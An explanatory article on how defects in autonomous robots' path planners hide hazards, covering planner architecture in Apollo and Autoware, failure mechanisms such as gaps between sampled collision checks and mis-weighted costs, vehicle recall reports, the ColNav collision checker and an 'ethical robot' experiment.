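# Path-planning bugs in autonomous robots: how they hide hazards and how they are traced to decision rules

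## What does a path planner decide, and what is a hidden hazard?

A path planner is the part of an autonomous robot's software that chooses the robot's next manoeuvre and the path and speed for carrying it out. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and many laboratory robots have one. The planner uses other software's estimate of what surrounds the robot to decide whether to pass an obstacle, wait behind it or stop, and separate software then drives the motors. An error in the planner's design, code or configuration (a defect, or bug) can therefore make the robot do something dangerous even when its sensors, motors and brakes all work as intended.

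The field uses the term "path planning" loosely. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of driving-system designs, uses it only for finding the way from origin to destination. It calls choosing a manoeuvre "behaviour planning" and choosing the exact trajectory "motion planning". Most problems with hidden hazards arise in these last two choices, so "planner" here means the software that makes them.

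### One decision, from sensors to wheels

In an invented example, a delivery robot is travelling along the edge of a street at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. A parked van blocks its path nine metres ahead. A cyclist is approaching from 21 metres behind the robot at 5 metres per second. If neither changes speed, the robot and the cyclist will both reach the back of the van in six seconds.

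The robot's software deals with this in four steps, which it repeats many times during those six seconds:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras and laser scanners collect raw data, and perception software turns the data into a list of objects: one van, stationary, and one bicycle, moving. Localisation software estimates where the robot itself is on its map.
2. **Prediction.** The software estimates how each object will move. The van will stay put and the cyclist will ride straight on.
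3. **Planning.** The planner compares candidate actions. The robot could pull out now, slow down and pull out once the cyclist has gone by, or stop behind the van. A sound planner picks the short wait.
4. **Control.** The control software converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, divides the work in much this way, with a separate routing module that selects the roads and lanes. So does Autoware, another open-source system, which its developers also intend for small robots. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the planner receives a map, the detected objects, a grid showing which areas are occupied or out of view, the state of the traffic lights, and the vehicle's own position, velocity and acceleration. It sends the control software a trajectory that usually covers 10 seconds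 in steps of 0.1 seconds. The control software's only job is to follow that trajectory accurately, even if the trajectory is bad.

### Candidates, checks and scores

In the planning step, the planner usually generates candidate paths, discards those that fail a safety check, scores the rest, and chooses one. The details vary a good deal between systems.

The planner in *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (2022) generates candidate paths by picking end points from the lane map and joining each to the vehicle's current state with a smooth curve. It then discards any curve the vehicle could not physically drive.

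The safety check in Autoware's *Trajectory safety filter* rejects a candidate if its data are malformed, if it leaves every mapped lane within three seconds, if it comes within two seconds of colliding with a predicted object, or if it exceeds the vehicle's limits (by default 16.7 metres per second, about 60 km/h, and 5 m/s² of acceleration or braking). These tests are decision rules, which are the conditions, thresholds, priorities or cost terms by which a planner accepts, rejects or ranks candidates. An engineer selects the filter's tests in a configuration file, where the default list is empty.

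Scoring normally relies on a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted penalties:

$$J(\tau) = w_1 c_1(\tau) + w_2 c_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n c_n(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a candidate trajectory, each $c_i$ measures one undesirable thing, such as delay or harsh braking, and each $w_i$ sets how much that thing counts. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total. A ranking package in Autoware works on the same principle, though it also rewards good qualities. It samples each candidate at 16 points half a second apart and measures progress, sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), time to collision, drift from the preferred lane and steering consistency. It gives the near future more weight than the far future and combines everything into a single score by adding.

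A candidate that fails a check is rejected, but a danger that only adds to a candidate's cost can be outweighed by a large enough saving of time. The 2022 planner treats collision as one of five cost terms, while Autoware's design uses time to collision in both the check and the cost. Scoring can also come before checking. *A Dynamic Motion Planning Framework for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2019) describes a planner that scores all the candidates, tests the lowest-cost one for collisions, and moves to the next only if that one fails, which saves the computing time of testing them all.

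This pattern persists in planners that use neural networks. Motional, a self-driving company, describes a learned planner that proposes a limited set of trajectories and ranks them with a trained model. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* lets rule-based planners and neural networks submit candidate trajectories to a common selector, which checks them and picks one. Autoware's *Trajectory Selector* runs the checks every 100 milliseconds. Autoware 2.0.0 includes the selector's code but does not yet launch it, and the default planner is still the rule-based one.

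The rules for passing a stationary vehicle show how much judgement goes into a few numbers. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* estimates whether the vehicle is parked by comparing how far it has pulled over towards the kerb with how far it could have. In ambiguous cases, the module also considers how long the vehicle has stood there and how near it is to a traffic light or crossing. The module requires a gap of at least 0.7 metres beside a parked vehicle, because a door may open or someone may climb out, but only 0.2 metres beside one that has stopped in traffic. It adds up to 0.3 metres to either gap where the road has room. If other traffic makes the manoeuvre unsafe, the module gives way. If the road is too narrow for the minimum gap, it does nothing and relies on a separate obstacle-stop function to keep the vehicle safe. The developers warn that such simple rules cannot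 guarantee freedom from collisions in complex cases, and say that a later stage should check the output more strictly.

### Apollo's scenes, stages and tasks

Real planners stack such rules in layers, and Apollo is the best-studied example. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study that searched Apollo's planner for dangerous behaviour, describes three layers in version 7.0.

The top level is the scene, a broad type of situation. Apollo has 14 scenes, including lane following, an unprotected right turn at a traffic light, valet parking and emergency stop. In every planning cycle, the software picks one scene based on the vehicle's location and destination, any signal from the person on board, and fixed features such as lights, signs and road layout. Each scene consists of stages that run in a set order. For the right turn, these are stop (halt at the line), creep (edge into the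 intersection) and cruise (drive through it). Each stage runs a series of tasks, which do the detailed computing and are shared by many stages. Some tasks are deciders, which choose low-level behaviour such as whether to steer around an object, and others are optimisers, which refine the points of the trajectory to make it more efficient.

Apollo would probably handle the van within lane following. A decider would determine whether the vehicle can edge past inside its own lane (a "nudge") or must borrow space from the next one, and optimisers would then shape the curve. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), which describes an earlier version, explains that making this decision before computing a smooth trajectory makes the vehicle's intention clear and leaves fewer trajectories to search. In that version, traffic rules are fixed constraints, while decisions to yield, overtake or nudge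 are negotiable depending on the scenario.

Picking a single scenario also saves computation. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) notes that Apollo computes no trajectories for inactive scenarios, whereas Autoware runs its lane-driving and parking scenarios in parallel and then selects between them. But if Apollo picks the wrong scenario, the code that would have handled the situation correctly does not run.

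### Defect, failure, hazard, harm

Suppose the delivery robot's planner has a bug. To save computing time, a programmer added a filter that deletes every object behind the robot before the collision check. The filter was reasonable while the robot only followed its own lane. Later, another programmer programmed the robot to leave its lane to pass obstacles, but nobody revisited the filter.

| Term | Meaning | At the van |
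|---|---|---|
| Defect | An error in design, code or configuration | The filter deletes the cyclist from the list of objects |
| Failure | The planner delivers a wrong result | It accepts "pull out now" as safe |
| Hazard | A state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm | The robot is in the cyclist's path, too close for the cyclist to stop |
| Harm | Injury, damage or another loss | The cyclist hits the robot and falls |

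The first half of this chain comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "fault" for what most programmers call a bug or defect. It places an "error" between fault and failure. An error is the part of the system's state that is incorrect and may later cause a failure. In the van's case, the error is the object list with no cyclist in it.

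The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A hazard therefore need not end in harm, since the cyclist may swerve in time. A broken part can cause a hazard but is not itself one. "Brake failure" is a possible cause, while "vehicle does not maintain safe distance from terrain and other obstacles" is a hazard, whatever caused it. Losses can include a failed mission, so a robot stuck behind the van all afternoon can also be a safety engineering problem.

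A hazard is hidden when the robot's safety check fails to detect it, an error called a false negative. The filter produces a false negative whenever it deletes a cyclist the robot could hit.

### Why a planner defect can stay latent

Deleting an item from a list is a valid operation, so the robot's program does not crash or write an error message. The trajectory also looks normal. It is smooth, stays within the speed limit and contains no malformed numbers. On a street with no cyclist, pulling out at once is the right action, so planners with and without the bug produce identical trajectories on almost every trip. An engineer watching recordings of those trips would see no sign of the bug.

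The defect shows only when an obstacle is wide enough to force the robot out and something faster arrives from behind in the same few seconds. Until then it is latent, or what Avižienis and colleagues call "dormant". They write that most faults left in large, complex software after development are of this elusive kind. Such faults become active only under complex combinations of internal state and outside input that are rare and hard to reproduce.

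Configuration can also keep a defect from being triggered. When Kim and colleagues tested Apollo's right-turn scene, the creep stage never ran. Apollo skips that stage if the vehicle leaves the stop line faster than a set threshold, and the simulated vehicle always did. Their tests therefore could not have exposed a bug in the creep code. A team that raised the threshold, or used the software on a slower vehicle, might run that code for the first time on a road.

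### Telling a planner defect from other causes

A test oracle is a rule for deciding whether a test run passed or failed. Kim and colleagues used three, which detect physical contact, a vehicle that stands still too long without good reason, and a failed mission, such as a destination not reached in time or an emergency stop not carried out. Runs that end in the same way form an outcome class, such as all collisions or all cases of immobility. These oracles check only outcomes, so a run would pass all three if the delivery robot cut in front of the cyclist, the cyclist swerved, and the parcel arrived on time.

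Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a program, or of a simplified model of it, to see whether a stated property always holds, so it can find a fault before any run has gone wrong. For the delivery robot, the property might be that it never enters the next lane while a moving object is less than two seconds from the same spot. If the model is small enough to search completely, the search either finds a sequence of events that breaks the property or shows that none exists in the model.

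A collision in the log does not prove that the planner was at fault. If perception missed the object, the planner may have responded correctly to wrong information. One test is whether a safe action was still available given the information the planner had at the time. Kim and colleagues describe a simulated crash in which Apollo did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. The detection was late, but Apollo needed only about 6.5 metres to stop at its configured maximum braking of 6 m/s². It did not brake that hard because the path optimisation, which favours a comfortable ride, limited the braking. The researchers attributed the crash to the optimisation. Earlier detection might also have prevented it. Avižienis and colleagues note that failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults, so a failure may have more than one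 "root cause", meaning a defect whose correction would have prevented it.

A bad specification is harder to separate from a planner defect. If the specification had required 0.2 metres beside every stationary vehicle, parked or not, a programmer could have implemented it exactly and the robot would still run into opening doors, because the error would be in the requirement. The distinction is less clear in practice because, as Kim and colleagues remark, standards for driving systems leave many such choices to the developers. The clearance value in a configuration file may be the only specification anyone wrote.

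Suppose a child steps out from behind the van half a metre in front of the robot, which has no room to swerve. Whether the collision was unavoidable depends on how far back the investigator begins, and on whether anyone required the robot to slow down beside parked vans. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs about 0.7 metres to stop, so every candidate action ends in contact once the child appears. At 0.5 metres per second, it would have stopped within about 11 centimetres. Some planners do slow down for such cases. Autoware has a module for people who may run out into the path, and the planner in *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* includes in its collision cost vehicles that it cannot see but predicts may be there.

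## How can a planner defect make a dangerous action look safe?

A planner evaluates possible actions using numbers it computes, such as distances, forecasts and scores. When a defect makes one of those numbers too favourable, a dangerous action can pass the same tests as a safe one, and the control software receives a smooth, well-formed trajectory. The table lists seven ways this can happen. The last column applies each to the invented delivery robot, which is planning to pull out around a parked van while a cyclist approaches from behind.

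| Mechanism | Where the error enters | At the van |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled collision check | The moments between checks | A thin signpost on the new path falls between two checked positions |
| Wrong shape or margin | The outline or clearance in the check | The outline leaves out the robot's open parcel lid |
| Wrong prediction | The forecast of how others will move | The forecast has the cyclist turning off before the van |
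| Under-scored risk | A term in the cost function | Hitting the cyclist costs little more than arriving late |
| Misplaced priority | The order of the rules | "Keep driveways clear" outranks "give way to traffic" |
| Wrong scene | The choice of which rules apply | The planner treats the parked van as one waiting in traffic |
| Old plan reused | The fallback when planning fails | The plan to pull out dates from before the cyclist appeared |

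### Gaps between checked positions

A moving robot passes through a continuous band of space, but many collision checks test its position only at separate moments. For each moment, the software places the robot's outline at its planned position and tests whether it overlaps an obstacle. If no test finds an overlap, the candidate path passes the check.

In a constructed example, a drone 0.5 metres long flies at 8 metres per second straight towards a pole 0.1 metres thick. Its planner checks for a collision every 0.1 seconds, so the checked positions lie 0.8 metres apart. The drone overlaps the pole from the moment its nose reaches the near side until its tail clears the far side, which is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 metres of travel. The planner rejects the path only if a checked position falls within those 0.6 metres. Otherwise, it reports the path as clear even though the drone would hit the pole. That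 happens for 0.2 metres out of every 0.8, so if all alignments are equally likely, the check misses the pole a quarter of the time.

In general, for speed $v$, checking interval $\Delta t$, robot length $L$ and obstacle thickness $d$ (both measured along the direction of travel), a miss is possible when

$$v\,\Delta t > L + d$$

and the chance of one, with random alignment, is $1 - (L+d)/(v\,\Delta t)$. The drone's planner cannot miss the pole at 6 metres per second or less, or if it checks every 0.075 seconds. A team that tested the drone at 5 metres per second would therefore never see the problem, and a later change to the speed limit would activate it. If the obstacle is also moving, $v$ becomes the speed at which the two approach each other. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Online Trajectory Planning for Car-like Robots in Highly Dynamic Environments*, warn for this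 reason that checking separate waypoints can lead to severe collisions with fast obstacles.

The one-in-four figure understates the risk for planners that refine their trajectories with an optimiser. A path through an obstacle often scores better than a path around it, so the optimiser tends to choose paths that cross obstacles between the checked positions. In *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance*, Guthrie (2023) simulated a car that had to cover 100 metres in 10 seconds with as little steering and acceleration as possible. The car was 5 metres long and the plan had 13 steps, so the checked positions were about 7.7 metres apart. By the inequality above, a wall up to about 2.7 metres thick can fit between them. When a thin wall was in the way, the optimiser planned a path through it. Guthrie notes that this can happen even if the optimiser starts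 from a path that goes around the obstacle. Programmers call the effect "tunnelling", because fast bullets in video games pass through thin walls in the same way.

When Guthrie replaced the wall with an obstacle too wide to jump, the car steered around it but clipped its corner between two checked positions. Corner cutting matters more than tunnelling for slow vehicles. *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors* (Shi, 2026) compared parking planners on 820 simulated cases. The car was 4.7 metres long and moved at no more than 2.5 metres per second, so it could not jump over an obstacle. One established method, which enforces a minimum distance only at the sampled moments, returned 345 trajectories that cut into an obstacle when that distance was 2 centimetres and 76 when it was 10 centimetres.

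This happens because the corner of a turning car follows an arc between two samples. The arc bulges out from the straight line between them by about $\ell^2/8r$, where $\ell$ is the distance the corner travels and $r$ is the radius of its turn. With a radius of 5 metres, the bulge is 2.5 centimetres when samples are 1 metre apart and 10 centimetres when they are 2 metres apart. Shi's planners also favoured trajectories that finished quickly, and these ran right up against the obstacles, leaving no room for the bulge.

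Checking for collisions more often takes more computing time. In *Design and Development of Autonomous Delivery Robot*, Gujarathi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) describe a five-kilogram robot they built to carry parcels around an Indian engineering campus. They acknowledge that checking at a fixed spacing will not always detect a collision, but say they used it to avoid excess computation. Infrared distance sensors and a bump sensor served as a backup.

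The log doesn't show this kind of miss, because every checked position has a positive clearance. An engineer who replays the trajectory at the same interval will miss it too.

### Wrong shapes and margins

Planners also save computing time by replacing the robot's true outline with a simpler shape. Gujarathi and colleagues used a circle with an added cushion and tested whether any point of an obstacle fell inside it. This is safe as long as the shape covers the whole robot. One of the planners in Shi's comparison kept each of the car's four corners inside its own obstacle-free box at every sample. It did not constrain the sides of the car between the corners, so a post could press into a door while all four corners were clear. It also did not constrain the motion between samples, and 16 of the 820 trajectories struck an obstacle.

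A shape can also become wrong after someone has tested it. If a workshop fits the delivery robot with a parcel box 10 centimetres wider than the old one and nobody updates the configuration file, the planner will calculate correctly from the old width and overstate the clearance by 5 centimetres on each side.

A plan's safety margin has to cover the difference between the planned path and the path the robot drives. Shi simulated cars following 219 contact-free parking plans with a 2-centimetre buffer. When the cars matched the planner's model, none touched an obstacle. When the planner had the distance between the axles wrong by 5%, up to 8 did. With a steering delay that had a time constant of 0.2 seconds, 18 did. The front corners of the simulated car are 3.88 metres from the rear axle, so a heading error of 0.3 degrees moves them by 2 centimetres, which uses up the buffer.

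### Wrong predictions

The planner checks a path among moving objects by comparing the robot's planned position at each future moment with the predicted position of every object at that moment. If a prediction is wrong, the planner can approve a dangerous path even when it makes the comparison correctly. The clearest real examples come from defect reports that companies have filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

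In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both halves of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear half then blocked the car's view of the front half. The software kept predicting that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down and the car braked too late.

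The robotaxi company Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a similar error involving a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle. One Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until someone changes the software, whereas two human drivers might have made different mistakes.

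Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect in how its robotaxi responded to a vehicle that crept out of a driveway and then stopped. Above 40 miles per hour, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the robotaxi's lane, base its path on that prediction, and be unable to respond in time. An empty Zoox robotaxi had collided with a car in Las Vegas that April. Stopping distance is one likely reason for the speed threshold. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour but only about 10 metres from 25.

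The word "confident" helps show whether such an error is a planner defect. If the prediction software reports that the other car may go or stop, the planner can look for an action that is safe either way, such as slowing down early. If it ignores the less likely forecast, the defect is in the planner. But if it receives only one forecast, marked as nearly certain, it may have chosen sensibly based on bad information. Zoox reported that a software update fixed the problem but did not say which part of the software changed.

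### Risk scored too low

A planner can detect an obstacle, predict its movement correctly and still drive at it, because the danger is only one term in a total. Suppose, in another constructed example, that a robot must choose between braking and continuing, and that it scores them as

$$\text{cost} = 10 \times \text{risk} + \text{discomfort} + \text{delay}$$

| Candidate | Risk | Discomfort | Delay | Total |
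|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Continue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Continue, with a defect that halves its risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The sound planner brakes because braking has a total of 1.5 and continuing has a total of 2.1. The defective planner gives continuing a total of only 1.1, so it continues. Its output looks normal because it scored both candidates, gave the riskier one a higher risk score, and picked the lower total.

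The defect is also hard to catch in testing. A correct planner continues whenever the true risk is below 0.14. The defective planner halves the true risk, so it continues whenever the true risk is below 0.28. The two planners therefore disagree only when the true risk is between 0.14 and 0.28. Both continue on an empty road and brake in front of a brick wall, so the defective planner would pass a set of tests made up only of easy cases and emergencies.

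Different defects can produce the same wrong choice. If the risk estimates are right but someone set the weight to 5 instead of 10, the planner assigns a penalty of 1.45 to braking and 1.1 to continuing, so the robot again continues. An investigator who knows only that the robot failed to brake cannot tell whether the estimate or the weight was wrong.

*FOCI* (2025) describes a planner that works from a three-dimensional scene made of many small fuzzy blobs. Its cost function adds a penalty for obstacles to a penalty for jerk. The paper lists as a limitation that the optimiser sometimes returns a smooth path that collides, because the reduction in jerk outweighs the obstacle penalty. The obstacle penalty depends on how much the blobs overlap, which does not always match how solid an object is. For instance, flat surfaces with text or patterns get a slightly higher collision cost.

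In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that must all hold for such a collision: the pole is within the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface; the perception software gives it a low "damage score"; it is in the car's intended path; and there is nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The affected software and maps had been in use since March 2022. The damage score condition implies that the software could register the pole as an object and still not treat it as something to avoid. Waymo changed both the software and the map, so either an accurate score or an accurate road edge might have prevented the crash.

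### Priorities in the wrong order

Some planners rank their rules instead of weighing them, and use the lower rules only to choose among the actions that satisfy the higher ones. This protects safety as long as the safety rules are at the top. Suppose a programmer ranks "keep driveways clear" above "give way to traffic from behind", and a delivery robot comes up behind a van that has stopped beside a driveway. The robot rules out waiting, because it would block the driveway, and pulls out in front of a cyclist. The log records that the robot obeyed its highest applicable rule.

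If a planner ranks its rules strictly, no amount of danger under a lower rule can change its choice, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough danger eventually outweighs the other terms. An error in the ranking stays hidden until two particular rules conflict, and then it produces the wrong action every time.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists an inappropriate priority as one possible reason its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that set off too early near stopped school buses and mentions a feature for not impeding priority vehicles.

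### Rules for a different scene

A planner that classifies a situation before choosing which rules to apply can correctly follow the wrong rules if the classification is wrong. For example, Autoware's minimum gap is 0.7 metres for a parked vehicle but 0.2 metres for one stopped in traffic. If the planner mistakes a parked van for one waiting in traffic, it will accept a path 0.3 metres from the van, and so will any later clearance check that uses the same classification.

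The hard cases are near the boundaries between scenes. For example, a delivery van that has just parked near a traffic light looks much like one waiting for green. Choosing the wrong scene matters more in Apollo because it runs the code for only one scene at a time.

### An old plan, reused

A planner has a deadline for finding each new trajectory. If it misses the deadline, the robot still needs a trajectory to follow, and one sensible fallback is the last plan that passed the planner's checks. That plan was safe when it was checked, but the planner is defective if it reuses the plan without checking it again against the current positions of other objects.

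A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres during a ten-second manoeuvre, so one who was out of sensor range when the planner approved it can reach the robot before the manoeuvre ends. If the fallback also carries over the old "no collision" result, the log will show a valid trajectory with a passed safety check.

Documented crashes of this kind are hard to find, and the concern rests mostly on planner research. Lin and colleagues point out that a complete path around stationary obstacles stays safe while the robot follows it, but a path among moving ones does not. Their planner therefore tests a set of gentle manoeuvres from the point where a partial plan ends, and accepts the plan only if at least one of them avoids a collision. The test assumes that obstacles keep the same speed and direction, which the researchers say was wrong most of the time in their tests with recorded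 pedestrians.

Using the unfinished new plan instead can be just as bad. Shi stopped several optimisers partway through 139 parking problems and examined the trajectories they had reached. With the conventional methods, 11% to 30% of the trajectories examined after the first usable one were unusable. A planner that sends whatever it has at the deadline may therefore send a worse plan than it had earlier.

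### ColNav: a margin that grows with time

Several of these errors grow as the planner looks further ahead. The cyclist is riding at about 5 metres per second, and the robot's estimate might be wrong by 0.5 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in direction. After one second, the cyclist could be about half a metre from the predicted position, either along the direction of travel or across it. After three seconds, the error could be about 1.6 metres along and 1.4 metres across. A fixed margin of half a metre is therefore about right for a prediction one second ahead but far too small for one three seconds ahead.

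*ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, November 2026), a collision checker, addresses both this problem and the gaps between samples. It treats time as a third dimension, so a robot moving across a floor traces out a tube. Two robots collide if their tubes intersect, because a shared point means they are in the same place at the same moment. ColNav widens the tubes of other moving objects the further ahead it looks. It keeps the robot's own tube at a constant width, on the assumption that the robot's position errors are small by comparison.

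The checker builds each tube as a mesh of triangles and sorts the triangles into nested boxes. If two large boxes do not touch, it can skip comparing the triangles inside them. One search covers the whole planning period and estimates when the first conflict would occur.

ColNav has two versions, which widen the tubes differently. ColNav-R assumes that the object's speed $s$ is wrong by at most $\delta s$ and its heading by at most $\delta\psi$, and that both stay constant. After time $t$, the margins along and across the direction of travel are

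$$a(t) = a_0 + \delta s\,t + s\,t\,(1-\cos\delta\psi), \qquad b(t) = b_0 + (s+\delta s)\,t\,\sin\delta\psi$$

where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the uncertainties in the object's present position. The figures for the cyclist come from these formulas, with $a_0$ and $b_0$ set to zero. ColNav-C takes its margins from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position and velocity from noisy measurements. It also allows for random acceleration and turning, so its margin can cover an object that does not keep going straight.

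Sudha and colleagues first drove a simulated robot along a fixed path, 20 times per setting, and counted how often each checker missed a real collision. They varied the margin from zero to three standard deviations of the estimated error. When two objects crossed the robot's path at two to three times its speed, enlarging a constant margin hardly changed the share of collisions missed. With a constant margin of three standard deviations, a continuous checker still missed 12.2% of collisions, while both versions of ColNav missed almost none. All the checkers had similar false-alarm rates, between 5% and 7%.

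A sampled checker with ColNav-R's growing margin also missed almost none, so in that test the growing margin accounted for most of the improvement and the continuous check added little.

The researchers then used each checker to guide a planner that chose among candidate speeds and directions, with margins of two standard deviations. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without colliding.

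| Checker | Margin | Turning objects, good sensor | Turning objects, poor sensor | Crossing traffic, good sensor | Crossing traffic, poor sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Constant | 0% | 0% | 95% | 80% |
| Sampled | Growing, as in ColNav-R | 15% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Continuous | Constant | 65% | 10% | 100% | 95% |
| ColNav-R | Growing | 55% | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| ColNav-C | Growing, allows for turns | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

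Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so the difference between 65% and 55% is two runs. The larger differences are more informative. With turning objects, a good sensor and the same margins, the sampled checker succeeded in 3 runs and ColNav-R in 11, which suggests that the gaps between samples matter when the forecast is poor. ColNav-R's margin covers errors in the estimated speed and heading but not a change of course, and with a good sensor it did no better than a constant margin. ColNav-C did better because its margin allowed for the error that actually occurred.

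A better check also does not determine how the planner uses the result. In these tests, the planner assigns a predicted collision a penalty of at most 5, which shrinks the further away the collision is. Stopping from cruising speed carries a penalty of 3. If a full stop were the only alternative, the robot would stay on course until the predicted collision was less than 1.2 seconds away.

ColNav's guarantee holds only if the object stays within the assumed margins, heading errors do not noticeably rotate the object's outline, and the software divides the robot's own curved path finely enough. ColNav-C's margin covers the chosen probability at each moment separately, so the chance that an object leaves the tube at some point during the whole period is higher than the chance at any single moment.

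### False alarms, and why wider margins are not enough

ColNav-C's success came with false alarms, which are reports of danger where there is none. When objects were turning, its false-alarm rate was up to five times that of ColNav-R.

False alarms can hurt people. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist riding alongside, and a motorcycle that was speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another Zoox vehicle wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle coming up between lanes, braked hard, and was hit by it. Zoox told the regulator, NHTSA, that such events were too rare and minor for it to consider either problem a safety defect, but it filed a recall in March 2025. NHTSA concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries.

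For a given check, a wider margin usually means fewer missed dangers and more false alarms. Lin and colleagues tested four planners in a simulated space 10 metres square with 40 moving agents, and all four succeeded less often as the safety margin grew. They counted both colliding and not arriving within 30 seconds as failures, so the result does not show how many robots got stuck.

In tight spaces, a safety margin can prevent the robot from doing its task. Shi calculated that covering a car with three discs adds a margin of up to 27.5 centimetres at the sides and 46.5 centimetres at the bumpers. In 16 of 20 standard parking problems, the car starts or finishes less than 46.5 centimetres from an obstacle, so a planner using the discs might reject the parking space. Guthrie makes the same objection to the usual remedy for tunnelling, which is to enlarge the obstacles and limit the robot's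 speed. A planner that rejects every candidate may have to stop in traffic or fall back on an old plan.

A margin that works at one speed may also fail at another. Padding the drone's pole by 10 centimetres on each side lengthens the overlap from 0.6 to 0.8 metres, which matches the distance between checked positions at 8 metres per second, so the planner no longer misses the pole. At 12 metres per second the checked positions are 1.2 metres apart, and the planner misses the pole in a third of alignments.

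Correcting the source of an error can work better than widening the safety buffer. When Shi simulated cars whose steering and acceleration limits were 20% lower than the planner assumed, 32 of the 219 plans led to contact. Widening the buffer from 2 to 10 centimetres only reduced the number to 28. Keeping the 2-centimetre buffer and having the planner use only 90% of the assumed limits reduced it to 12.

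Extra caution about one obstacle can bring a robot closer to another. In Sudha and colleagues' trials with a real robot, ColNav-C steered well clear of a moving vehicle by taking a longer route around a stationary obstacle. Its closest approach to an obstacle averaged 19 centimetres, compared with 39 centimetres for ColNav-R, though each had only five runs and the results varied widely.

The delivery robot's filter deletes every object behind the robot, so a cyclist there is no longer on the list when the planner checks for collisions. A safety margin of any size would not help, because the planner only applies margins to objects on the list.

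## What did checking a small robot that predicts harm reveal?

Outsiders can rarely trace a collision to a decision rule in a commercial planner, because companies publish only short accounts of what went wrong. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers in Bristol and Liverpool made this possible for a much simpler robot by publishing its rules, scores and failures. They also used model checking to look for situations in which the rules would let someone come to harm.

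### Scoring harm before acting

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", software that simulates each candidate action before the robot takes one and estimates the harm to the robot and anyone nearby. In their worked example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. A safe outcome has a danger score of 0, a low-speed collision scores 4, and falling into the hole scores 10.

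| Candidate action | Robot's score | Human's score | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human's score is the same for every action, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. If the human's scores differ, it takes the action with the lowest one, even if that action harms the robot. Here it moves ahead right, because a bump is less harmful than a fall.

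The researchers tested the idea in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot stood in for a human. It drove straight ahead, could not detect the hole, and turned away from anything its infrared sensors picked up at close range. The first robot could therefore keep it out of the hole by getting in its way.

Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible destinations for the robot, looking 10 seconds ahead for each. Because there were so many candidates, the researchers replaced the table with a weighted sum that put the human first. It combined a pull towards the robot's goal, a stronger pull towards any "human" in danger, and an allowance for the danger to each robot. The 0, 4 and 10 illustrate the principle, but the physical robot didn't use them.

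On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. With one human, it rescued the human in every run. With two humans, who started at equal distances from the hole, it did much worse:

| Humans rescued | Runs (of 33) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

It rescued at least one human in 19 runs, or about 58%.

### Why it sometimes rescued nobody

In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield writes that there was clearly time to rescue one of the two humans, but that the robot "dithers". Videos of the failed runs show it starting towards one human, then turning towards the other, and reaching neither in time.

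The engine started over every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. This helped when there was one human, because the engine assumed that the human would continue in a straight line, which was never quite true, and each restart corrected the error. But when two humans were in equal danger, a tiny change in position could reverse the choice. The robot did better when chance broke the tie, for example because one human had set off slightly earlier.

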